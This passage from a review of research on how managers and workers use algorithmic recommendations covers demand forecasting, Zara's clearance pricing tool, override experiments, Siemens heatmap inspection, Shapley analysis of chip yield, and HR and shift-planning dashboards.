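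Knowing what is on the list doesn't stop her from averaging, though. A third experiment was therefore designed to move people away from weighting altogether, so that they would depart from the algorithm only because of their private information, as in the last row of the table. This reduced error by 34%. An earlier paper, *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, applies a similar idea by having a firm ask its staff how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast for information it doesn't use, instead of asking them for a complete forecast. The paper proves, in simplified models, that this gives more accurate predictions when people's judgements contain random error. The intuition is that a planner who forecasts from scratch also re-estimates the ordinary 1,000 filters, which the algorithm does better, and so adds her own errors to that part of the forecast.

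The size of these gains may not carry over to a real company. A customer's confirmed order for 600 filters is easy to recognise as private information, but much of what planners know is vaguer, such as a salesperson's optimism or a feeling that the market is turning. A planner can see from a list of the algorithm's inputs that it lacks this information, but she still has to judge whether the information is reliable.

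There is good evidence, however, that such knowledge can raise profits. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* reports a large field experiment at an American car-parts chain. Letting people adjust the inputs to the stocking algorithm raised profits by 4.92% on average, according to the editors' overview. The gains were largest for products with high margins, those with little sales history, or those from large suppliers. The experiment tested human adjustments, not explanations, but it shows that a firm could lose profit if an explanation merely persuaded its staff to leave the forecasts alone.

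### An algorithm's forecast beside a colleague's

In the Cologne experiments, people made their own forecast before they saw the algorithm's. Kotzian, Weißenberger and Prinz (2025) argue in *Not So Averse After All* that this common design exaggerates people's resistance to algorithms, because people become attached to a number they have worked for and know the reasons behind it, but aren't given reasons for the algorithm's number. Attachment can't explain the differences between the three Cologne groups, because everyone made a first forecast, but it may have led all three to give the algorithm's advice less weight.

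Higher-level managers often choose between forecasts that others have prepared instead of making a first forecast themselves. In two experiments, Kotzian and colleagues in Düsseldorf therefore gave practitioners two ready-made forecasts, one from a person and the other from either a second person or an algorithm. Participants used them to form their own forecast, which would go to a superior. The researchers found very limited aversion to algorithms.

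Explaining a forecast made participants use it more, but the effect was weak and about as large for human forecasts as for algorithmic ones. Research on explanations usually tests them only on algorithms. The result suggests that people respond a little to reasons from any source, and that opacity isn't a handicap specific to algorithms.

Pinzger (2025), in *The effects of disclosing an algorithm's inner workings and analytic thinking*, tested a similar choice at Ulm University. Participants played the chief executive of a toy company setting a demand forecast for a new product. A product manager expected sales of 70,000 units, while a data scientist's algorithm predicted 50,000. Some participants also learned how the algorithm worked, for example that it classified news articles and social media posts as positive or negative, and that its developers had kept training data separate from validation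 data. Afterwards, participants stated how much weight they had given each source.

The clearest result comes from Pinzger's second experiment, which compared low, medium and detailed levels of information. More information increased reliance on the algorithm, but only up to a threshold. The increase fits the Cologne findings, because people are unlikely to think an algorithm that analyses news is too simple. The threshold suggests that a firm gains little from providing more than a moderate amount of detail.

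Pinzger's participants reported their own reliance, which may differ from what they did. Because the task had no true sales figure, we also can't tell whether the people who moved towards 50,000 were right to do so. In the first experiment, Pinzger excluded 104 of the 300 participants, almost all for failing a question about the algorithm's data. Participants answered that question after reading either the short or the long description, so the exclusions may have left groups that were no longer comparable.

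If explanations have only a weak effect, other factors must decide which forecast managers use, and Kotzian and colleagues tested several. Trust in a forecast didn't affect whether participants used it. Participants presumed that their superiors were more sceptical of algorithms, but this didn't affect their use of the forecasts either. That is a little surprising, though people in a survey experiment have much less reason to worry about a superior's opinion than they would at work.

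Past performance mattered more. Participants noticed and made use of a human forecaster's better record, but they often failed to notice when an algorithm had the better one. An algorithm had to outperform the alternative by much more before they saw it as superior, and even those who did tended not to act on that view. Firms therefore can't assume that planners will find out for themselves how good a forecasting tool is. Firms could show them its record, though doing so had no clear effect on adherence in the bread shop experiment.

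## Clearance prices at Zara: showing managers what the tool maximises

Participants in the Cologne experiments were told how an algorithm calculated its forecast. At the Spanish fashion retailer Zara, pricing software recommended the prices that would bring in the most revenue, but managers were used to a different goal, clearing stock. Zara tried to persuade them to accept the software's recommendations by showing them the figure that it maximises.

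Twice a year, Zara sells off the season's remaining clothes over ten to twelve weeks. In each market, a country manager supported by a small pricing committee decides every week how far to cut prices. The manager prices whole categories at once. For example, all basic skirts that cost between €24.99 and €35.99 during the season might go on sale at €19.99. Even so, the winter 2010 sale began with more than 200 categories of women's clothes to price. Prices can't rise during the sale, and once two categories share a price, they must keep the same price as each other until the sale ends.

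Before Zara had the software, managers worked from weekly stock reports and followed a rule of thumb. The report told them how long each category would last at its current rate of sale:

$$\text{weeks until sold out} = \frac{\text{units in stock}}{\text{units sold per week}}$$

If 300 skirts were left and shops were selling 50 a week, the skirts would last six weeks. The manager would cut the price if the sale had four weeks to go, but leave it alone if it had eight. She would also merge categories so that she had fewer prices to set. Managers usually aimed to sell at least 90% of the stock.

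Selling all the stock may not earn the most money. Suppose shops could sell 70 of the last 100 skirts at €19.99, or all 100 at €12.99. The higher price brings in €1,399 and the lower one €1,299, and at the higher price Zara can still sell the 30 leftover skirts to a wholesaler.

### The pilot and the rollout

The pricing tool forecasts demand at each permitted price and looks for the prices that will bring in the most revenue over the rest of the sale. It shows the manager a recommended price for each category and the forecast revenue. If she types in another price, it recalculates the revenue forecast.

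Caro and Gallien (2011), in *Clearance Pricing Optimization for a Fast-Fashion Retailer*, describe the pilot, which covered the clearance sale of the autumn-winter 2008 season. In Belgium, the tool suggested prices for 12 groups of more classic women's clothes, while staff priced eight groups for younger women by hand. In Ireland it was the other way round, and seven other western European countries priced everything by hand. The researchers judged the result by a ratio that Zara calls Y:

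$$Y = \frac{\text{revenue from clearance and liquidation}}{\text{value of the clearance stock at regular prices}}$$

With the tool, Y rose by 2.7 percentage points in Belgium and 2.6 in Ireland, or about 6% more clearance revenue. The Irish results also suggest why a country manager might distrust the recommendations. Irish shops sold only 80.3% of the clothes the tool priced, while Belgian shops sold 89.9% of the same groups at prices set by hand.

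Managers followed nearly all of the tool's recommendations during the pilot, but the country manager and the pricing committee discussed every case where the tool's price differed from the one staff had worked out by hand. Zara expected managers elsewhere to follow the tool voluntarily, because their pay rose with the revenue they generated.

Managers often didn't follow the tool's price recommendations. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, analysed 374,366 pricing decisions from seven clearance campaigns, beginning with winter 2010. In that first campaign, managers followed 61.0% of recommendations in the 34 countries where Zara owned the shops and 46.4% in the 22 countries run by franchises. Own-store managers worked at headquarters in Spain and had to use the tool, though they could override it. Franchise managers worked at separate companies and could ignore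 it. Both groups set prices below the recommendation more often than above it. Often, the tool recommended leaving a price unchanged and the manager cut it.

### How the old rule persisted

Zara had modelled the tool's screen on the old reports, so run-out times were still prominent. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca suspected that managers were still using them, and tested this with the winter 2010 data. In company-owned markets, each additional week a category needed to sell out raised the probability of deviating from the tool by 2.3%, and each additional price to set within a product group raised it by 6.8%. These are relative increases on an average probability of 39.0%, so they amount to 0.9 and 2.6 percentage points.

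Slow-selling stock had much the same effect in franchise countries, but having more prices to set made franchise managers slightly less likely to deviate from the tool's recommendations. They may have seen the tool as a help with heavy workloads. The researchers also suggest that own-store managers, who worked alongside their peers, felt more need to prove themselves when the work got harder.

Run-out time has a small effect. On these figures, ten extra weeks of stock would raise the probability of deviating by only about nine percentage points, so most overrides must have had other causes as well. Better evidence for the old rule is that managers who deviated typically cut prices more deeply than the tool recommended and left themselves with one fewer category.

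Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca attribute this to status quo bias, the tendency to stick with familiar ways of doing things, though they concede that field data cannot prove a bias. One sensible reason to clear stock quickly, as Caro and Gallien explain, is that old clothes take up space that shops need for the new collection. The tool allows for this by reducing the number of different prices as the sale goes on, which lets shops consolidate their displays. But a manager who thought this wasn't enough for her shops would also have cut the price of slow-selling stock.

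Other workers also seem to check an algorithm's advice against what they already believe. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* summarises a field experiment in which ridesharing drivers were less likely to follow an algorithm's advice on where to go when it conflicted with their own experience of a location.

### Two changes to the screen

In the summer 2011 campaign, Zara added Y to the screen, so a manager could see how much of the stock's full-price value she had recovered so far in each product group. A year later, Zara added a reference point beside it, the manager's own Y for the same group in the same week of the previous year.

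A Y of 42 means that clearance has so far brought in 42% of what the stock would have earned at regular prices. Few people could tell from that number alone whether clearance is going well, but a manager who sees that it was 38 at the same point last year knows she is ahead.

Together, the two changes disclosed the tool's objective and told the manager how well she was meeting it. Neither explained how the tool forecasts demand or why it recommended a particular price. Knowing the objective helps because a recommendation can look like a mistake to someone pursuing a different goal. For example, a manager who wants to empty the shelves sees no point in holding the price of a slow-selling skirt, even if she understands the forecast well.

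Zara made both changes in every country at once, which left no untouched group for comparison. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca therefore compared franchise managers with own-store managers, who had helped to develop the screen and whose adherence was already higher. This difference-in-differences method subtracts the change in one group from the change in the other:

$$\text{effect} = (F_{\text{after}} - F_{\text{before}}) - (O_{\text{after}} - O_{\text{before}})$$

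*F* is adherence among franchise managers and *O* is adherence among own-store managers. Anything that affects both groups equally, such as a better forecast, cancels out.

Showing Y alone had no significant effect. After Zara added the previous year's figure, franchise adherence rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to own-store adherence, from a starting level of 46.4%. The increase was 15.3 points among the franchise managers who had followed the tool least, while adherence fell by 4.7 points among those who had followed it most. Part of this contrast may be regression to the mean, because managers with unusually low or high adherence in one period tend to be closer to the average in the next. Regression to the mean alone would not raise the average for all franchises.

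UCLA Anderson Review's *Old Ways of Thinking Cause Managers to Disregard Analytics* reports that own-store managers' adherence rose only slightly, and that they had begun to take Y into account before it appeared on the screen. Growing familiarity with the tool could explain the rise, since adherence increased by about 1.3 points with each campaign in which a manager had used it.

### What else could have raised adherence

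The changes may simply have reminded franchise managers that the tool existed. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca reject this explanation because showing Y should then have worked as a reminder too. Their argument is reasonable, but some managers may have needed a second reminder. Managers may also have needed a year to get used to Y, and would then have followed the tool more in 2012 even without a reference point. Zara never showed the previous year's figure to only some managers, so the data can't separate these explanations.

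The comparison also assumes that adherence in the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel. The gap between the groups was fairly stable over the three campaigns before the reference point, which supports this assumption. Only one campaign in the data came before Zara added Y, so there is no earlier trend to check for that change. Own-store managers also saw the new screen, so if it raised their adherence at all, the method understates the effect on franchises.

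Another problem is that nobody recorded the price each manager had in mind before seeing the recommendation. If the tool began recommending prices closer to those franchise managers already preferred, their adherence would rise even if they hadn't changed their minds.

The evidence on revenue is weaker. Both adherence and Y were higher in winter 2013 than in winter 2010, and the franchise countries had moved closer to the company-owned ones on both measures. But changes in fashion, stock and consumer spending over those three years could also have affected Y, and the paper disguises the values, so readers can't tell how large the improvement was. IESE Insight's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* states that managers who deviated more earned less revenue. But those managers may have had harder markets, which would lower revenue and make big markdowns more tempting.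 The pilot is still the best evidence that following the tool raises revenue.

### When overrides lose money and when they add it

The pilot compared the tool as a whole with manual pricing, but did not test whether managers should follow every recommendation. The best evidence on that question comes from firms that randomly blocked or allowed overrides.

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports one such test at a car-parts retailer, where merchants decide which parts the shops stock. Their overrides of the tool's decisions lowered profitability by 5.77% on average. Overrides raised profitability for products whose sales were still growing but lowered it for mature and declining ones, which fits the earlier evidence that managers help most where sales history is short.

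In the newer car-parts experiment described earlier, *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, merchants raised profits by adjusting the forecast that went into the stocking algorithm. In the 2020 study, merchants overrode the tool's decision instead. This difference may explain the opposite results, but the two studies also covered different stocking decisions, so comparing them can't establish whether it does.

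The gain was also very uneven across products. In the web appendix to the newer experiment, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele divide its 17,476 products into tenths by the gross margin each earned in the previous year. The top tenth accounted for about two-thirds of the net gain in profit, and the top two tenths together for 97%. The adjustments reduced profit on some low-margin products, but merchants adjusted low-margin products almost as often as high-margin ones (79% against 82% among established products).

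The appendix also shows why someone with useful information can still make a forecast worse. If $\varepsilon$ is the algorithm's error and $\eta$ the merchant's adjustment, the variance of the final error is

$$\text{var}(\varepsilon + \eta) = \text{var}(\varepsilon) + \text{var}(\eta) + 2\,\text{cov}(\varepsilon, \eta)$$

Every adjustment adds some noise, var(η). Adjustments reduce the total variance only if merchants tend to adjust upwards when the algorithm is too low and downwards when it is too high, reliably enough to outweigh that noise. In the experiment, adjustments added 2,361 to the variance and removed 4,130, so forecasts improved overall. Forecasts could have got worse if merchants had had slightly worse information or made larger adjustments.

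The closest parallel to Zara is Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer. Its algorithm sets prices by default, and category managers can override them with a bigger discount, which must be the same in every country. In *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) randomly blocked overrides in two experiments, each lasting about two weeks. They ranked the overrides beforehand by comparing the predicted profit margin at the manager's price with that at the algorithm's price.

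The first experiment included only overrides in the worse half of this ranking, while the second covered the whole range of products. The table shows how blocking changed revenue and profit on the products that managers had wanted to discount.

| Overrides that Huelden and colleagues blocked | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: worse half only | −60% | +237% |
| Second experiment: all | −38% | −13% (not significant) |
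| Second experiment: worse half | −21% | +11% (not significant) |
| Second experiment: better half | −51% | −32% |

The 237% is so large partly because the starting profit was small, and some of these products would have made a loss. Blocking the better half of the overrides cost Zalando about a third of the profit on those products, even though its algorithm is mature. Huelden and colleagues think these overrides help because Zalando limits how far the algorithm may change a price in one week, and a manager who knows that a style has gone out of fashion can go beyond that limit. The bad overrides probably result largely from the uniform discount, which ignores differences between countries.

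The experiments could make blocking a discount look more profitable than it was, because two weeks is a short time to judge the effect. When Zalando blocked a discount, the unsold clothes stayed in the warehouse, and the firm may have had to sell them later for less.

Overrides can also serve someone other than the firm. In the observational study covered by FM magazine, 37% of managers' overrides for independently owned shops reduced the stock the model recommended, compared with 7% for the company's own shops. Managers reported that the independent owners seemed more careful with cash and saw the model as a sales ploy, and giving in to them led to worse stocking decisions. Zara's franchises are also separate businesses, and they departed from the tool more often. If their owners wanted stock turned into cash quickly, showing them Y would not have changed that. However, Caro and Sáez de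 Tejada Cuenca do not think misaligned incentives caused the deviations.

Judging by the pilot, the extra adherence at Zara probably raised revenue on average. But the study counts every abandoned override as progress, even if the manager knew something about her market that the tool did not. After both changes, managers still rejected more than 30% of recommendations on average, and if Zara resembles Zalando, some of those rejections were worth keeping. Zara could look for them with little extra work, because its tool already forecasts revenue at both the manager's price and its own. The firm could rank overrides by the difference and ask managers to reconsider only those with the largest forecast revenue losses.

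## Factory quality: explanations that improved decisions

The strongest evidence in favour of explanations comes from work such as inspecting circuit boards, where a worker can tell whether the AI is right by looking at the board. A country manager at Zara, by contrast, cannot know whether a recommended price is right until shops have tried it.

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, argue that a black-box system wastes its users' expertise. Someone who can't see why a board got a bad score can't compare the reason with what she knows about boards. They expected explanations to help experts follow the AI more often when it was right and overrule it more often when it was wrong, even though explanations don't make the AI itself more accurate.

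### Circuit boards at Siemens

They tested this in 2021 at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, with an entire shift of 56 production workers, quality engineers and team leaders. The analysis covers 48 of them, who had an average of 13.8 years' experience. Each had 35 minutes to approve or reject 200 images of printed circuit boards, 28 of which showed a defect such as a missing or wrong component.

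Everyone saw a quality score from 0 to 100 and a picture of a faultless board for comparison. They knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could make mistakes, but not how often it did. The researchers randomly chose who would also see a heatmap, which coloured the areas the AI flagged as possible defects. In the final sample, 26 people had the heatmap and 22 did not.

The AI calculated the score by comparing each image with images of faultless boards. The heatmap showed where the board differed from them, with blue for normal areas and yellow or red for unusual ones.

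The main measure was balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to faultless and defective boards:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{faultless boards approved}}{172} + \frac{\text{defective boards rejected}}{28}\right)$$

A worker who approved every board would be right about 86% of the images but have a balanced accuracy of only 50%.

| Result in Senoner and colleagues | Score only | Score and heatmap |
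|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% |
| Share of defects that workers found | 82.0% | 93.0% |
| Followed the AI when it was right | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Overruled the AI when it was wrong | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| Time per image | 5.01 seconds | 4.88 seconds |

The heatmap raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.3 to 12.0. The AI would have reached 95.6% on its own, and workers who saw only its score were less accurate than that. With the heatmap, 73% of workers did better than the AI alone.

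The two improvements in reliance differ greatly in size. Senoner and colleagues report in a supplement that the AI was wrong about only five of the 200 boards, so overruling 96.9% of its mistakes instead of 86.4% is a difference of about half a board per worker. Workers with the heatmap overruled about three correct verdicts each, compared with about 13 for workers with only the score. Nearly all of the gain came from workers overruling fewer correct verdicts, and the evidence that heatmaps help people catch the AI's mistakes is based on five images.

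The sample was also small. The researchers excluded eight people, six of them from the group without heatmaps, and five of those six had run out of time. With all eight included, the gain is still 8.1 points, so the exclusions did not create the effect. Defects were more common than in normal production, which may have made everyone more suspicious, but both groups saw the same boards.

### What a heatmap adds beyond pointing

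A heatmap shows a worker where to look. A red circle around the same spot might have worked as well, but nobody at Siemens tested one. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), the AI-written caption for a similar circuit-board heatmap includes a warning that the heatmap shows where the model detected an anomaly, but not why the anomaly occurred or what type of defect it is.

A laboratory experiment suggests that much of the benefit of an explanation can come from showing people where to look. In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023) had people look for faulty bars in images of chocolate moulds. Participants always knew whether a simulated AI had classified the mould as faulty, and in half of the experiment they also saw a box around the supposed fault. The researchers had placed these boxes by hand, so the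 boxes did not reflect any model's reasoning. They still made people faster, and they improved performance when they marked the real fault.

When a box marked an intact area and the fault was elsewhere, people made more errors than they did without a box. Eye tracking showed that they spent less time searching the rest of the mould and looked at the real fault less often. Müller and colleagues connect this to three decades of research on visual cues in tasks such as luggage screening and mammography, where accurate cues greatly improve performance and inaccurate ones greatly impair it.

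A heatmap's value therefore depends on whether it highlights the right place. The Siemens heatmaps came from a direct comparison with faultless boards, so they probably lit up where something looked different. Heatmaps for other kinds of model can be much less useful to an inspector. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) compared heatmaps with the actual defects on silicon wafers, the thin discs from which manufacturers cut chips. The correlation was between 0.015 and 0.042 for three of the four neural networks, and 0.318 for the fourth. Such a heatmap might still show correctly what the network responded to, but an inspector who used it to find defects would often look in the wrong place.

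The Siemens result is also unusually favourable. Müller's *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (2024) reviewed 68 user studies of this type of explanation and found that it often made no difference to performance or even worsened it. When people had to judge the image itself, explanations usually helped only where the AI was right. Nobody seems to have repeated the Siemens experiment in another factory. The newer evidence is indirect. It includes Haag's meta-analysis, *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (2025), which found that explanations were not the decisive reason AI support improved performance.

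### Checking the explanation against the board

Senoner and colleagues think the heatmap worked because it let workers verify the AI's verdict. Fok and Weld (2023), whom Müller cites, similarly suggest that explanations help only to the extent that people can use them to check whether the AI is right. A worker who sees a yellow patch can look at the same spot on the faultless board. She rejects the board she is inspecting if a component is missing and approves it if the patch marks only dust, all within a few seconds.

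An allocator at Tapestry had no such check. She could recalculate the moving average, but she could not learn from it whether eight customers would want the bag. A list of the algorithm's inputs gives a demand planner at least a partial check.

Siemens workers could check the AI's advice against a picture of a faultless board, which is a plausible explanation for the result there. The researchers didn't test this, which would have meant, for instance, taking the picture away from some workers. In their parallel experiment, heatmaps raised the balanced accuracy of 113 radiologists looking for lung lesions by 4.7 points, but radiologists with heatmaps overruled less of the AI's wrong advice than those without (50.8% against 57.7%). Healthy chests vary, so radiologists have no standard image to compare an X-ray with. That could be why heatmaps didn't help them with wrong advice, though the AI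 was also less accurate and the heatmaps came from a different method.

Expertise is another possible reason, which Senoner and colleagues partly tested by giving the circuit-board task to people from an online work platform. Balanced accuracy was 72.4% without AI, 81.4% with the score and 87.6% with both the score and the heatmap. The heatmap added 6.3 points, nearly as much as the 7.7 it added among factory workers. Experts did better overall, but the heatmap evidently also helped people without years of factory experience. The picture of a faultless board probably replaced some of the knowledge they lacked.

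In daily work, inspectors may also benefit from learning quickly whether they were right, because they can find out when a heatmap tends to mislead, but this is only an inference. In the experiment, workers submitted a decision and moved on to the next image, and the researchers describe no feedback in between, so quick feedback probably doesn't explain this result.

Some factory decisions can't be checked against a clear right answer. A circuit board either works or doesn't, but Müller points out in *Can visual decisions be manipulated by explainable artificial intelligence?* that many real decisions depend on subjective criteria, such as whether a flawed piece of food still looks edible. A heatmap can direct an inspector's attention to the flaw, but the inspector still has to decide how much it matters.

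### From importance scores to a choice of machine

Explanations can also help a factory decide what to change to reduce defects. For *Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Improve Process Quality*, Senoner, Netland and Feuerriegel (2022) worked with Hitachi ABB Power Grids, a Swiss-based maker of high-power semiconductors. One of its transistor chips went through 200 production steps, and the company tested the chips only at the end. Engineers could see when a batch had a poor yield (many of its chips failed the test), but not which step was responsible.

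The researchers trained a model to predict yield from 3,614 measurements, such as gas pressure and particle counts, for 1,197 past batches. They then calculated Shapley values for the measurements and combined them into an importance score for each step:

$$\text{importance of step } k = \sum_{j \in P_k} \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} |\phi_{ij}|$$

*P*ₖ is the set of measurements taken at step *k*, *M* is the number of batches, and *φ*ᵢⱼ is the Shapley value of measurement *j*, its contribution to the predicted yield of batch *i*. Suppose a step has two measurements and there are two batches. The first measurement contributes +3 in one batch and −5 in the other, which averages to 4 because the formula uses absolute values. The second contributes +1 and −1, which averages to 1. The step's importance is the sum of these averages, 5. If the formula kept the signs, the contributions would largely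 cancel out and the step would seem unimportant.

Two steps stood out. Step 25, which implants impurities into the silicon, scored 4.18, and step 166, which etches material away, scored 2.30. Of the 200 steps, 159 scored below 0.1.

The company could use these scores to decide where to look, but not what to do. Engineers couldn't set the measurements directly, but suggested that the values might depend on which machine handled the batch. The researchers therefore averaged the contributions again for each machine, this time keeping the signs. The averages for the three implantation machines were −13.4, −11.4 and +2.4, and those for the four etching machines ranged from −13.5 to +1.6. The proposed intervention was to send this product through the best machine at each step and use the others for work where they would do less harm.

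To test the proposal, the company split a new batch of 24 wafers into four groups of six. The groups took different routes through the two steps but were otherwise processed on identical machines. The table shows their yields on a scale where 0 is the worst past batch and 100 the best.

| Yield in Senoner, Netland and Feuerriegel | Worst etching machine | Best etching machine |
|---|---|---|
| Worst implantation machine | 38.2 | 85.7 |
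| Best implantation machine | 50.6 | 86.0 |

The best route scored 47.8 points higher than the worst, but most past batches hadn't taken the worst route. The average past batch scored 82.1. Compared with that average, the best route reduced yield loss, the share of chips that fail, by 21.7%. If 10 in 100 chips had failed before, about eight would fail with the best route.

The company then applied the method to another chip and changed two etching steps. Yield loss was 51.3% lower in the two months after June 2020 than from February to June. This evidence is weaker because the company had no comparison group and had picked the chip for its low yield, which might have partly recovered without the changes.

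### Whether importance justifies action

A high importance score alone doesn't justify changing a production step. The model learned from correlations, which, as Senoner and colleagues acknowledge, may not be causal. Suppose a factory sends its thinnest wafers to one machine, and thin wafers crack more often. If the data don't include thickness, the Shapley values will attribute the extra cracks to the machine, but moving the wafers to another machine wouldn't reduce the cracking.

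Splitting one batch into four groups that differed only in their route largely rules out this problem. Engineers also found plausible physical causes afterwards. One type of etching machine had a loading mechanism that scratched the wafers, and the two weaker implantation machines were prone to particles that made chips fail. The importance scores only helped the company choose what to test, and the evidence for the new route came from the experiment.

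The experiment also shows that a step's importance score can differ greatly from the effect of improving it. Implantation scored higher than etching, but once wafers went through the best etching machine, a better implantation machine added only 0.3 points. The researchers explain that the score also reflects how often the company had used the bad machines in the past. A manager who had money to fix only one step and chose the top-ranked one would have gained much less from this batch than one who chose etching.

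The scores identified steps that other methods had missed. A linear model gave the etching step no weight, and in the second application the company's usual combination of correlation analysis and expert knowledge had not identified either of the two steps. The study tested the interventions that came out of the analysis, but it had no comparison group of engineers working without the Shapley values, so it can't show how much the explanation improved the engineers' decisions.

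The method also cannot detect the effect of anything that never varies. If an oven has always run at the same excessive temperature, there are no cooler batches to compare, so the method gives temperature no importance even if it ruins many products. Someone has to change the temperature on purpose to find the problem.

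## Hiring and shift planning: explanations for managers of staff

A manager who hires one candidate never learns how the others would have done, so she can't test an importance score she doubts the way an engineer can, by running a few wafers through the machine and measuring the yield. The candidates she turned down may also ask her why.

In the OECD's survey of managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States, most thought algorithmic management had improved their decisions by giving them more information, speed and autonomy. Yet over a quarter of those using the tools could not follow their logic, and about as many found accountability unclear. A manager can hold both views, since software that finds a gap in next week's shifts saves her time even if she can't see how it found the gap.

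Managers in the United States commonly believed that the tools reduced bias, while those in Europe and Japan were more likely to think they had no effect or increased it. The survey did not cover hiring decisions.

### A candidate ranking with and without explanations

Kalff and Simbeck (2025), in *Explained, yet misunderstood*, looked at the dashboards that recruiting software vendors advertise and found that most explained nothing about their AI results. They rebuilt part of a dashboard that ranks job applicants. The top applicant had an A grade but a much lower skill match than the applicants below, and the screen didn't explain why.

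In their online experiment, 410 HR managers in Germany first judged this plain dashboard. Each then judged one of three versions with an explanation, which the researchers assigned at random:

- "Important features" listed factors that had influenced the ranking, without saying how strongly. It was a simplified form of feature importance.
- "What if?" gave counterfactual explanations.
- "Ranking criteria" described in general terms what the model looks for.

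Managers rated how trustworthy, transparent, comprehensible and useful each dashboard was, and whether they could act on it. They also answered yes, no or "you can't tell" to five statements about it, such as "The person in second place has more suitable skills". Random guessing would give 1.67 correct answers on average.

All three explanations improved managers' opinions a little. The average rating rose from 3.10 to 3.31 with important features, from 2.81 to 3.10 with counterfactuals, and from 2.85 to 3.11 with ranking criteria.

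Kalff and Simbeck expected the effects to depend on AI literacy, meaning the knowledge, skills and attitudes that let someone understand and assess AI systems. They asked managers how far they agreed with 15 statements, such as "I can explain how AI applications make decisions", and used the answers to divide the managers into three groups. The table shows the average number of correct answers out of five, before and after the explanation appeared.

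| Explanation in Kalff and Simbeck | Low AI literacy | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important features | 2.70 → 2.48 | 2.75 → 2.95 | 1.98 → 3.35 |
| Counterfactuals | 2.93 → 2.36 | 2.59 → 2.32 | 2.29 → 2.55 |
| Ranking criteria | 2.73 → 2.17 | 2.68 → 2.20 | 2.48 → 2.04 |

Managers at every level of literacy gave fewer correct answers when the dashboard showed ranking criteria, even though they preferred that dashboard. Counterfactuals also reduced correct answers among managers with low literacy, but made no clear difference to the others. Only managers with high literacy who saw important features improved by more than chance could easily explain.

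Kalff and Simbeck think the detail in the ranking criteria overwhelmed people. Or it may have made them feel better informed than they were. One of the five statements was "The data foundation is known", and someone who has just read a list of criteria may agree with that too readily.

### How far to trust the dashboard results

All the managers saw the plain dashboard first, and there was no comparison group that saw it twice. They may have answered the second set of questions less carefully because they were tired or bored. If that alone cost them 0.3 correct answers, the ranking criteria lowered understanding by only about 0.2. The order may also have raised the ratings, because people who see a bare screen and then a fuller one can guess which one the researchers expect them to prefer.

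The order was the same for all three explanations, so it can't easily explain why their effects differed. At each level of literacy, managers with ranking criteria did worse relative to where they had started than those with important features. That comparison is probably the most reliable result in the table, although Kalff and Simbeck tested each explanation against the plain dashboard and not against the other two.

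The group with the largest improvement, from 1.98 to 3.35, started unusually low, not far above guessing. The two other groups with high literacy scored 2.29 and 2.48 on the same plain dashboard. Kalff and Simbeck call the low score astonishing and consider whether something was wrong with the group, though random assignment can produce such differences by chance. If chance was the cause, part of the gain is regression to the mean, as may have happened at Zara. Had the group started at about 2.4 like the others, the gain would have been roughly 1.0 instead of 1.4. That would still be the largest change in the table, and no other group reached 3.35 on any dashboard.

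The literacy scores are also doubtful. In all three experimental groups, managers who rated their own AI literacy as low got more answers right on the plain dashboard than those who rated it as high. Kalff and Simbeck take this as a sign of overconfidence. The plain dashboard left a lot unexplained, and people who think they know AI well may be less willing to answer "you can't tell". If so, the scale partly measured confidence, and a firm that used it to choose people for training might pick the wrong ones.

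The paper concludes that explanations improve opinions only among people with at least moderate literacy, but this finding is weaker than it sounds. Ratings rose only slightly less in the low-literacy group (0.2 to 0.3 points) than in the high-literacy group (0.3 to 0.4 points). The low-literacy group had only 91 members, or about 30 for each explanation, so an increase of the same size was harder to tell from chance.

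The dashboard experiment shows that an explanation can make HR managers like a system more while they understand it less, but it can't show how this affects hiring, because no one in the experiment chose a candidate. A manager who misreads the ranking criteria might still invite the right people to interview, because she also reads their CVs. By contrast, the demand planners who predicted better after seeing a list of the algorithm's inputs had information of their own to combine with the forecast, and the researchers scored the result.

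In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 people in the United States who use AI systems at work, including an HR recruiting director. The director said that at his firm the AI recommendation is the starting point, and anyone who disagrees has to explain why to the team. He said that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending".

If other firms work this way, an explanation may push recruiters further toward the top-ranked candidate. A recruiter who accepts that candidate can copy the reasons from the screen, while one who prefers the second has to write her own. Recruiters also need to be able to justify their choices for legal reasons, which makes a ready-made justification more attractive.

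### Advice on nurses' shifts

Shift planning is easier to study than hiring in one respect, because the manager can compare a suggestion with the plan in front of her. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) tested a prototype with 16 staff at a German hospital. Twelve were ward managers or assistant ward managers, who draw up shift plans, and four were nurses, who work the shifts.

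The prototype showed a plan for a ward of 22 nurses with invented names and suggested changes to single shifts, such as giving someone a day off instead of an early shift. It used fixed rules to find changes that reduced the plan's total penalty points. A plan got points for having too many or too few nurses on a shift and for breaking scheduling rules, such as the limit of five working days in a row.

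In one version of the screen, each suggestion came with a short reason, based on the part of the penalty that the change reduced most. If a day off for one nurse removed four penalty points for overstaffing and one for too many working days in a row, the reason would be "reduction of overstaffing". Unlike some written rationales, this reason comes from the calculation itself. But it doesn't show the manager what the calculation leaves out, which in this case was the nurses' own wishes. Several participants wanted the software to consider these wishes, and one said a person should check the plan because colleagues have so many of them.

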